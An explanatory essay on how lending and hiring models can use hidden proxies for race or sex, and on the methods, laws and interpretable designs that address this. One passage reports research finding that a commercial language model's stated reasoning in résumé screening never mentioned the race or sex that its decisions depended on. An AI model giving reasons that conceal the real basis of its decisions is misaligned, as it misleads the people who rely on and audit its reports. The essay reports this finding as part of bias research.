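A lender could test a language model that assesses loans in the same way. It would change one detail of an application at a time and repeat the decision often enough to separate a real effect from random variation. This would show whether a stated reason affects the outcome and whether an unstated one does. But the lender can only test the details someone thinks to change.

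## Latent features that stand in for a protected characteristic

A firm usually can't test whether its model uses race or sex by changing them in an application, because it has already left both out of the inputs. The model may still use them if it can infer them from the other inputs. A latent feature that stands in for race or sex in this way is a proxy, and it can affect decisions even if nobody at the firm intended it to.

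### How a model rebuilds what the firm left out

Suppose a lender has 21 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has a new phone or applied at night. Applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. For each input, the answer is "yes" for 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. These figures, and all later ones for groups A and B, are invented.

Guessing an applicant's group from any one input would be right only 60 per cent of the time. But a hidden unit can give every input a weight of 1 and have a bias of −10, so that it fires when at least 11 answers are "yes". If the inputs are otherwise unrelated, guessing "group A" when the unit fires and "group B" when it doesn't would be right about 83 per cent of the time.

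Training tends to produce such a unit if group membership helps to predict the outcome in the training data. In hiring data, for example, group membership would help to predict who was hired if past managers had favoured one group. An analyst who checks the inputs one by one would find only 21 weak associations. Removing one of those inputs would barely help, since the other 20 together still identify the group about 81 per cent of the time.

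A model can sometimes infer a protected characteristic by combining inputs that individually reveal nothing about it. Suppose that members of group A either have a new phone and apply at night or have an old phone and apply by day, while members of group B either have a new phone and apply by day or have an old phone and apply at night. If half of each group has a new phone, neither input alone helps predict the group, but the two together identify it perfectly. Images can contain less obvious combinations, which may be how neural networks identify race from chest X-rays.

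### Association and influence

With enough inputs, a model could almost always work out a protected characteristic, so a firm needs to know whether it does so and uses the result. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use in a way that separates these questions. They look at the quantities a program computes on the way to its output. One of these counts as a proxy if it meets two conditions:

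- Its association with the protected characteristic is at or above one threshold.
- Its influence on the output is at or above another.

For a latent feature X and a protected characteristic Z, the association is

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about the feature once we know the person's group, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the group once we know the feature, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the feature and the group are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other.

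The influence is the chance that a decision changes when one randomly chosen person's value of the feature is replaced with another's:

influence = Pr[ decision(x, h(x)) ≠ decision(x, h(x′)) ]

Here x and x′ are the two people and h is the feature. This is activation patching, averaged over random pairs.

The made-up lender's network illustrates the definition. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, and members of group A move house more often. Address changes are m = 0.7 for 400 people in group A and 100 in group B, and m = 0.2 for everyone else. All applicants use 0.9 of their credit limit. One in five has missed payments (d = 0.6) and the rest have none. This proportion is the same in both groups, and among people who move often and people who don't.

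The unit h2 is then 0.5 for frequent movers and 0 for others. Knowing someone's group leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about h2, and knowing h2 leaves 0.72 bits about the group. The uncertainty about both together is 1.72 bits, so the association between h2 and the group is 1 − 1.44/1.72, or 0.16. The unit h3 is 0.6 for frequent movers and 0.1 for others, so it has the same association with the group.

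Replacing h2 can change a decision only for the 20% of applicants who have missed payments, because the others are far below the cut-off. Half of the random replacements differ from the original value, so the influence of h2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. h3 has zero influence because its output weight is zero. With thresholds of 0.10 for association and 0.05 for influence, the results are as follows.

| | h1 (heavy use with missed payments) | h2 (recent moves) | h3 (heavy use with recent moves) |
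|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the group | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Influence on decisions | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Proxy? | No | Yes | No |

The network declines applicants who have both missed payments and moved recently. These applicants make up 16 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B, although the two groups have identical payment records.

The firm chooses the thresholds, and the association scale is not intuitive. A firm that set its threshold at 0.2 would not flag h2, even though a guess based on h2 identifies a person's group correctly 80 per cent of the time. The definition also requires data on each person's group, which many lenders don't hold.

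### Hard cases for the definition

The association has to run in both directions, because a rule against any input that predicts race would forbid most machine-learning models. It would also forbid a bank from lending only in two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. The postcode predicts an applicant's race, but race does not predict whether the applicant lives in one of the two chosen postcodes. Datta and colleagues consider this use of postcodes harmless.

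They also describe a bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants, then hides this by making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably refuse. These extra offers even out the bank's figures, so a comparison of offer rates by race shows no disparity. The program still meets the definition because it computes a quantity that predicts race and uses that quantity to decide.

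A feature that tracks the group and also predicts repayment is more difficult. Suppose that 9 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B default. This could come about in two ways:

- In both groups, 10 per cent of frequent movers default and 5 per cent of other people do.
- Moving makes no difference, and everyone in group A has a 9 per cent chance of default and everyone in group B a 6 per cent chance.

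In the first case, h2 contains real information about risk. In the second, frequent movers still default more often overall (8.4 per cent against 6.6), but only because more of them belong to group A. The network would then be using recent moves as a substitute for group membership. An analyst can distinguish the two cases by comparing the default rates of movers and non-movers within each group. The definition gives h2 the same result in both cases, because neither of its thresholds involves repayment.

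In Datta and colleagues' scheme, the software finds the proxies and a person decides which are acceptable, for instance because the business has a legitimate need for them. This division of labour seems right, but it means a firm can't defend or condemn a feature with the two scores alone.

A proxy can also be spread over several weak features. Suppose that five units, each based on a different input, replace h2 and each contribute 0.03 of the declined applicant's risk of 0.50. Removing any one of them lowers the risk to 0.47, and the applicant is still declined. Removing all five lowers it to 0.35 and reverses the decision. Each unit's association with the group may also be too weak to reach the threshold. In the example with 21 inputs, each input has an association of 0.015, but the unit that combines them has an association of 0.20.

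Datta and colleagues' software can find some proxies of this kind. When a program adds several terms together, the software also tests smaller sums of those terms, so it could detect a proxy formed by five units that feed into one total. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss many weak proxies that enter the calculation in different places. Finding those would require testing far more combinations.

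The definition also depends on how a programmer writes the model. Datta and colleagues give four properties that any definition of proxy use should have:

- A model that takes the protected characteristic as an input, and whose output depends on it, uses it.
- This remains true if a perfect predictor of the characteristic replaces it.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
- A model whose inputs are unrelated to the characteristic does not use it.

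They prove that no definition can have all four if it considers only which outputs go with which inputs, so they look at the steps of the calculation. The drawback is that their definition might give different results for two models that treat every applicant identically. For example, the equivalent version of the lender's network replaced h1 with three other units. If h1 were a proxy, a search of single units could flag it in the original and find nothing in the equivalent version. A search that includes sums of units would flag both, because the three units add up to a rescaled copy of h1.

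### A vendor's method for removing proxies

FICO sells networks in which each latent feature depends on very few inputs, usually no more than two. The FICO post *Fighting Bias*, by Scott Zoldi, presents this design as a way to expose and remove bias. An analyst plots each latent feature's activations separately for each group. If the curves differ, the analyst forbids the network from combining the inputs behind that feature, retrains it, and repeats the check until no feature's curves differ.

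FICO tested its networks on a well-known set of US census data, in which 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn more than $50,000. It trained an ordinary network and one of its own to predict who earns that much, with race and sex as inputs. The ordinary network used race and sex, while FICO's dropped them and performed about as well. But when FICO skewed the data more heavily, its network formed latent features that differed between groups. FICO acknowledges that its method is not guaranteed to remove bias from such data.

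The post is a vendor's account of its own product, and its evidence is thin. It gives no figures for how the predictions differed between groups. Dropping sex as an input also does not show that a network has no proxy for it. The standard version of the census data records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a network with access to that column would lose little by dropping sex.

The check also measures only association, so it would flag h3, which has no effect on anyone, along with h2. Forbidding combinations would not fix h2 either, because h2 depends on a single input. Still, a network with a few readable features is much easier to check than one with thousands, and a firm could add an influence test to FICO's procedure.

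### Race and sex in language models that screen job applicants

A language model has no short list of inputs from which a firm could remove race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how such models choose candidates for job interviews. They gave each model real résumés and changed only the name to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. They also added one of four instructions not to discriminate.

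In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and interview rates for the two races differed by less than 2 per cent in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, even with the instructions still in place. The difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial differences of 6 to 9 per cent when they were given Meta's company description and answered yes or no.

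Whenever the added details caused a bias, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the bias remained at a similar size after they removed it. Such a bias still exposes an employer to legal risk, because US employment law forbids decisions based on race or sex, whichever group they favour.

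Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Removing names would not be enough to stop a model from favouring candidates by race. When Karvonen and Marks took out the names and added membership of a college's alumni group, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

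They then changed the activations of the four open models. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they averaged the activations for each group at every layer. The difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, gave a direction for race and another for sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

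v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v · u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if the averages for Black and white candidates were 4 and 2, every candidate's value would be set to 3. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

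The bias fell below 1 per cent in most cases and below 2.5 per cent in all. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest loss in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 per cent.

Changing the directions changed the decisions, which is evidence that the model relied on them. The college experiment strengthens this evidence because changing directions taken from unrelated examples, where names signalled race, also removed most of the preference for Howard over Georgetown. That makes it less likely that the preference reflected something other than race, such as prestige.

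The intervention requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the commercial models. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. The résumés came without detailed job descriptions. Their measure is also an average, so opposite effects on individual candidates could cancel out.

Another method may not work as well. In an earlier experiment that Karvonen and Marks discuss, Nguyen and Tan tried to erase race from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their method, distributed alignment search, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. The two experiments used different models, prompts and methods, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

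### What US law says about proxies

US discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact covers a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the policy serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet.

Until 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test", in wording that NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces to 1977. The CFPB removed that wording in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

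The rule still bans some proxies. As Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. Datta and colleagues' definition is quite different, with two thresholds and no requirement of intention. Nobody designed h2, which emerged in training. Unless someone at the lender kept it to disadvantage group A, it would probably be lawful under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, however strong its association and influence.

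Other laws still cover unintentional proxies. The Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The change does not affect state laws that recognise disparate impact.

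In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement under state law with Earnest, a student lender. Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest had chosen the college default rate as an input, so it was much easier to find than a latent feature would have been.

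PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning associated with Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending. A rental history could contain the same information as h2, because it can show how often someone has moved.

The courts could still overturn the CFPB's rule. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, including BLDS, a company that does statistical analysis for banks, sued over the rule in May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend it, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the parties will file written arguments into January 2027.

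### What a firm wants to know under each theory

Under disparate treatment, the most important evidence shows who chose each input, what reasons they gave, and whether anyone knew that a feature tracked a protected group when they approved the model. The latent features matter mainly because they help the firm identify which choices to ask about.

Under disparate impact, a firm starts with the outcomes, such as the decline rates of 16 and 4 per cent. It then needs to find the cause, show that the cause serves a business need, and look for a less harmful alternative. Knowing about h2 helps with all three. The lender can test whether recent moves predict default within each group and calculate what would happen without h2.

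If the lender removed h2 and kept its cut-off of 0.40, it would approve all 1,000 applicants, because nobody's risk would exceed 0.35. If it also lowered the cut-off to 0.35, it would decline everyone with missed payments, who make up 20 per cent of each group. Either change would close the gap, but the second would double the number of people declined and leave group A worse off than before. The lender would need repayment data to choose between them.

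### Whether finding a proxy creates evidence against the firm

A cautious lawyer might advise a firm not to look for proxies. If nobody knows that h2 tracks a protected group, it is hard to argue that anybody intended it to. Once an analyst writes a memo about it, a plaintiff could cite the memo as proof that the firm knew and kept using the feature. The CFPB's rule makes this worry more serious, because intent is now the main issue under the agency's reading of ECOA.

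However, knowledge is not the same as intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished acting "because of" a policy's effect on a group from acting "in spite of" it. A lender that kept h2 because it predicted default within both groups could make the same distinction, although a court might not apply it the same way under ECOA. The lender's position would be much weaker if its own tests had shown that h2 predicted only group membership.

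Section 1002.15 of Regulation B also gives lenders a limited privilege for testing themselves. The privilege covers only tests, such as sending people to pose as customers, that create information the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. The lender must also act to correct any likely violation it finds. A comparison of past approval rates does not qualify. It is unclear whether an ablation would, because its results are new but come from existing applications.

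Ignorance gives a lender little protection against a disparate-impact claim, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the lender knew about the disparity. Someone with data on the lender's decisions could find the gap between groups A and B without access to the network. A mortgage lender that had never examined h2 would then have to justify it for the first time in court. A firm that makes only car loans in a state without a disparate-impact law has a stronger incentive not to examine its model's features, at least while the CFPB's rule stands.

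## Models built so that their latent features can be read

A firm could avoid much of this investigation by training a model whose latent features people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that firms should do this whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

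Rudin's main concern is that an explanation of an opaque model may not be faithful to it. The explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the firm could discard the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. Even an accurate imitation may use different inputs. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and the simple model relied on race. But COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so the simple model didn't show whether COMPAS itself used race.

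This argument works well against LIME, which fits a second model, but not against ablation, which changes the original model and measures the result. Still, ablation takes effort and can mislead, so a readable model would be preferable if it predicted equally well.

Rudin thinks a readable model can usually match the accuracy of an opaque one, provided the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. In that project and others of its kind, Rudin found no problem that needed an opaque model. The COMPAS risk score needs more than 130 items of information, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending about as well. The useful test for a lender is whether a model can stay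 readable and accurate while forming combinations such as h1, which a scorecard can't form unaided.

### FICO's limit on the inputs to each unit

FICO's patented method starts with an ordinary network and simplifies it. Zoldi and Rahman describe the following steps:

1. Train a network in which every input variable feeds every hidden unit.
2. Train it with a penalty on the weights, so that most of them shrink to zero.
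3. Keep each hidden unit that now has at most N inputs. N is usually 2, because people can't easily picture more than two dimensions.
4. For each remaining unit, record its activation for every training case. Then train a small network, with the same penalty, to reproduce those activations from that unit's inputs.
5. Repeat with the units of the small networks until every unit connected to the input variables has at most N inputs.

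The penalty changes what the training procedure minimises:

cost = prediction error + (λ/p) Σ |w|

Here the sum runs over the weights w, p is the number of training records and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step also moves every weight a fixed distance towards zero. If that distance is 0.01, a weight of 0.03 reaches zero after three steps unless it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty, while a weight of 0.80 hardly changes.

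In one of FICO's examples, a unit has four inputs: the share of accounts never paid late, the number ever 60 days overdue, the number with balances of $500 or more, and the total number of accounts. Two rounds of imitation replace it with three simpler units. One combines the share never paid late with the number ever 60 days overdue, another combines that share with the number with balances of $500 or more, and the third uses only the total number of accounts.

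Every unit in the made-up lender's network already meets the limit of two inputs, since h1 and h3 have two each and h2 has one. The penalty would also tend to remove h3. As long as h3's output weight is zero, its input weights don't affect the prediction error, so the penalty can shrink them without making predictions worse. A reader could then draw each remaining unit as a curve or a surface. The lender could use the network directly or, as FICO suggests, export h1's definition and add it to a scorecard as a new column.

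A network can meet the limit on inputs per unit and still compute a feature that depends on many inputs. The hidden unit in the earlier example fails the limit because it adds up 21 yes-or-no answers, and its total identified an applicant's group 83 per cent of the time. But ten units could each add two answers, an eleventh could pass on the last one, and a unit in the next layer could add these eleven numbers and subtract 10. This would give the same result as the original unit for every applicant, and every unit connected to the inputs would meet the limit. If the limit also covered later layers, the network could add the numbers two at a time over several layers. Step 4 could easily produce such an arrangement, because it trains the small network to match the old unit. An analyst who compared groups only on the readable units would see eleven weak differences and could miss the strong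 one.

According to the patent, simplifying a network can lose subtle distinctions between small groups of people. The patent proposes grouping cases that produce similar activations in the original network and training a separate simplified network for each group. The reader then has several models to understand. A lender would also have to check whether the groups correlate with race or sex, since they come from the latent features of the opaque original network.

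The patent says simplification is possible "without perceptible loss in predictive power" but gives no measurements. *Deep But Explainable*, a set of FICO slides (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019), reports that a neural network improved KS by about 15 per cent over a scorecard for a portfolio of home equity loans. KS is the largest gap between the shares of bad and good borrowers who fall below any one cut-off. The 15 per cent figure is for the full network, before simplification. For the FICO Score itself, neural networks improved KS by less than 2 per cent, although building the model took 40 hours of work instead of 800.

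These figures come from the company that sells the method, and they don't isolate how much the limit on inputs reduces accuracy. FICO's test on census data measures this more directly, and the simplified network performed about as well as an ordinary one, but the test covers only one dataset. The small gain for the FICO Score does fit Rudin's view, because a lender that gains little accuracy from a network has little to lose by simplifying it.

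### Additive models

An additive model has a stricter constraint. Each input variable has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

log-odds of default = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and β is a constant. In a neural additive model, a separate small network computes each curve. A reader can see the whole model as one chart per input.

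The additive structure that makes the model easy to read also prevents it from representing h1. In the lender's network, the effect of missed payments depends on how much of the credit limit a person uses, but an additive model has to add the same amount to the score of everyone with the same number of missed payments. A designer can restore the combination by adding a term for that pair of inputs, which a reader can still plot as a surface. But 23 inputs have 253 possible pairs, so the designer has to choose a few or give up the short list of charts.

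Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, measured the loss on two public datasets, one of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and one, from a Kaggle competition, of about 121,000 borrowers. They also trained a monotone version, in which more or longer payment delays can never improve a score. They did this by penalising curves that sloped the wrong way and increasing the penalty until none did. The table gives the AUC of each model.

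| Data | Logistic regression | Ordinary neural network | Neural additive model | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.736 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Kaggle | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Neither constraint measurably reduced performance. But the ordinary network had only two hidden units, which Chen and Ye found sufficient for these data, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks or data with important combinations.

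The charts showed faults that the AUC did not. In the Taiwan data, customers who were four months late defaulted less often than those who were three months late, perhaps because collection agencies had stepped in or because the worst borrowers were missing from the sample. The additive model copied this pattern and lowered the risk for some long delays. In the Kaggle data, it treated payments 30 to 59 days late as worse than payments 60 to 89 days late, so a borrower who was a month behind could have improved their score by waiting another month. The monotone version corrected both errors. Even then, a reader could see from one chart that the model's curve for the latest month's payment status was flat beyond a two-month delay, which Chen and Ye consider wrong.

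In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an additive model with a layer of hidden units whose meanings they chose before training. They divided 23 input variables into ten named subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history, with one to four inputs each. Each subscale is a small scoring model that estimates the chance of default from its own inputs, and the final model takes a weighted sum of the ten estimates. An analyst therefore does not have to work out after training what each unit detects, as they would for h1.

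The subscales also assign points in a way that guarantees monotonicity. One input is an outside estimate of creditworthiness, where higher is better. An applicant receives 0.782 risk points if the estimate is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. An applicant with an estimate of 33 receives all four, or 2.893 points, while an applicant with 73 receives only the last two, or 1.363. Since none of the points can be negative, a better estimate can never raise the risk.

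On about 10,000 home equity applications, this model had an AUC of 0.806. A two-layer network with the same thresholds had an AUC of 0.800, as did XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Results varied by about 0.025 between test samples, so these differences mean little, but none of the opaque models did better. Most of the improvement came from the thresholds. Without them, the two-layer network scored 0.750.

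The model can also list reasons directly. For one applicant with an estimated risk of 95.2 per cent, Chen and colleagues took the two largest subscales and the two largest factors within each. The list was easy to read, but two of its four factors were "average months in file is 48 or less" and "69 or less", so it gave only three different reasons. Reading the model also doesn't reveal how its inputs were calculated, including the outside estimate of creditworthiness, which its supplier derives from other risk markers.

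### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Additive models need inputs that each mean something on their own, and a single pixel in an X-ray doesn't. A concept bottleneck model addresses this by predicting in two stages. The first stage scores concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second stage, usually a simple weighted sum, predicts the bird's species from those scores alone. A reader can see which concepts led to the answer, and can correct a wrong score to see whether the answer changes. The first stage is still an ordinary opaque network, so the reader can't see how it produces the concept scores.

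The design works as intended only if each score reflects its concept and nothing else. Suppose a lender trains a network to score "heavy use of credit" between 0 and 1, and the network gives 0.90 to heavy users who have moved recently and 0.99 to heavy users who haven't. Both scores correctly indicate heavy use, but the second stage can use the difference to detect recent moves. Researchers call this leakage. The lender could then send a notice that attributes the effect of a recent move to credit use.

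A designer can largely prevent leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before the second stage, which turns a "soft" model into a "hard" one. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of each kind with an ordinary network on three sets of photographs. The table shows how often the models identified the subject correctly.

| Photographs | Ordinary network | Soft concept models | Hard concept models |
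|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |

For birds, the bottleneck barely reduced accuracy. PartImageNet has too few concepts, with only 40 for 158 kinds of object, and a model given the true concepts identified only about 12 per cent of the objects. The soft models still got 71 to 75 per cent right, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that the concept labels do not contain. Their concept scores were 98 to 99 per cent accurate, so a firm that checked only whether the concepts were correct would not have detected this extra information.

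This surplus is a useful test. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. On PartImageNet, leakage is roughly 60 percentage points. According to the same paper, correcting a concept in a leaky model can make its predictions worse, because the correction removes the extra information that the second stage was using.

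Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the right ones, and then retrains the model. If the model depends on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test and found no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in LF-CBM, a design that needs no hand-labelled concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain how a model can do well with meaningless concepts. If an image's activations have d dimensions and already separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably preserve the separation. High accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts' names matter.

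Published leakage scores can also mislead. A common one compares how much each predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals, then averages over the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest score, 0.0017, scored low because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a separate route for leakage, and a firm would need to test for them separately.

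Even a concept that doesn't leak may not match its label. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute had replaced another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 per cent of the time, which suggests that they had memorised which attributes go with which species. In Pascal-Part, only about 5 per cent of the evidence for a part came from the area of the photograph that showed it. A hospital that used a concept bottleneck for X-rays would want both kinds of test before telling a doctor that the model had detected an enlarged heart.

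### Learned features for credit histories

Credit data often include monthly histories, which analysts usually compress into averages, maximums and counts. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested whether a network could learn better summaries without breaking a rule that a worse record must never improve a score. Two of the latent features follow these formulas:

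eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the record for month t. The first feature is a running level in which old months fade at a rate set by α, a number between 0 and 1. The second is the worst month so far, and a third is the lowest value so far. If someone uses 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 of their credit limit in three months, α is 0.5, and g₁ and g₂ leave the numbers unchanged, then the running level goes from 0.2 to 1.0 to 0.9. The worst month rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and stays there. Raising any month's figure can only raise these features or leave them unchanged.

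In the main experiment, g₁ and g₂ were neural networks that combined fifteen measures of delinquency and risk for each month. Their weights could not be negative, which preserves the guarantee. A reader can therefore verify the direction of every effect. But the networks are harder to read than the additive models, because a reader can't plot a function of fifteen inputs or easily say what the combination stands for.

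Tan added the three features to models of 458,913 American Express customers under different rules. Each model's score combined a ranking measure with the share of defaults found among the riskiest 4 per cent of customers. A model with no restrictions scored 0.783.

| What the final model could use | Loss compared with no restrictions | Gain from the three learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 188 columns, no restrictions | None | None detectable |
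| 87 columns, each with a fixed direction | About 0.014 | About 0.003, but possibly zero |
| 15 summaries, each with a fixed direction | About 0.090 | 0.004 to 0.005 |

The learned features helped only when the rules had removed other sources of the same information, and they recovered about 5 per cent of the performance lost under the strictest rules. The fifteen summaries included a measure of volatility that was exempt from the direction rule. Without that exemption, the gain was 0.009 to 0.011. A second dataset, from the lender Home Credit, showed the same pattern. The AUC was 0.814 without restrictions, 0.801 with only columns of fixed direction and 0.646 with thirteen summaries. Adding the learned features to those thirteen summaries raised the AUC by 0.041 in one run. On data that followed only two to eight measures over time, the learned features generally added nothing to ordinary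 summaries.

These figures qualify Rudin's claim. Requiring every input to move the score in a sensible direction reduced accuracy only slightly, while reducing a detailed record to a short list of scores lowered it a lot. The unrestricted American Express model was more accurate, but it moved its score the wrong way in 9 to 15 per cent of tests that worsened a customer's record, which a lender would find hard to defend.

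Economic change was a harder test. Tan trained models on loans made in 2004 and 2005, from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, and tested them on loans made between 2007 and 2009. Serious delinquency rose from 1.3 per cent for loans made in 2004 to 9.8 per cent for those made in 2007. When Tan changed only the random numbers used in training, the effect of the learned features switched between a gain and a loss.

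Tan then let unemployment and house prices control how quickly the influence of old months faded and how much each month counted. The guarantee still holds because neither series depends on the borrower's record. The AUC on the crisis loans rose by 0.015 to 0.021, and by 0.006 to 0.013 in a repeat with loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company. At an approval rate of 80 per cent, the Fannie Mae gain would have avoided 9 to 21 defaults for every 10,000 loans approved. Adding the same two series as ordinary inputs lowered the AUC by 0.002. During the pandemic, the gain was about 0.005 for Fannie Mae and not clearly above zero for Freddie Mac.

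The Home Credit data could not include economic conditions because the country was secret. On that data, adding the original features reduced a competition's stability score on later, hidden weeks from 0.260 to 0.132 in one set and from 0.209 to 0.044 in another. Tan is the only author and registered the study's plans in the project's own files, not with an outside registry, so it would be valuable for another team to repeat the study. Even so, the results are a clear enough warning that a feature with a guaranteed direction can stop being useful when conditions change.

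Linking the features to the economy also complicates the reasons a lender gives. An applicant's score can worsen because unemployment has risen, even if nothing in their own record has changed. Tan says the reasons on adverse action notices would have to stay stable and understandable when this happens, but does not test whether they would.

### Simple parts and simple models

A feature with a simple formula can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 0.7a − 0.4b), where a is the hour of the application and b is the age of the applicant's phone. The unit is within FICO's limit and easy to plot, but a reviewer would struggle to say why it should predict default. A simple feature can also be a proxy. h2 is as simple as a unit can be, but it acted as a proxy for group membership when one group moved house more often. Readable features make such problems easier to find, but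 someone still has to look for them and decide what to do.

A model can also be hard to read because it has many parts, even if each part is simple. If a network has 100 units with two inputs each, spread evenly across 23 input variables, each variable appears in about nine units. To see how credit use affects an applicant's score, a reader would have to combine about nine surfaces, each of which also depends on another variable. In an additive model, one chart shows that effect. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep about seven things in mind, give or take two. A hundred units far exceed that limit, while the ten subscales are close to it.

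For a lender with a modest number of meaningful inputs, the evidence favours trying an additive or monotone model first. Such a model takes little computation to train, and the lender can compare its accuracy with that of an opaque one. If the opaque model is clearly better, the gap suggests that combinations of inputs matter and gives the lender a reason to look for them. The case is weaker for a lender with hundreds of overlapping inputs, because even an additive or monotone model can then be too long to read.

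### Language models with named concepts

None of the tabular designs transfers directly to language, because a word has no fixed effect that one curve could show. The company Guide Labs has instead tried to build named concepts into a large language model. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model that can trace each piece of text it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

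Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is promising, but measuring how much the constraint reduces performance would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model without it. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the question more directly, using models trained across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale.

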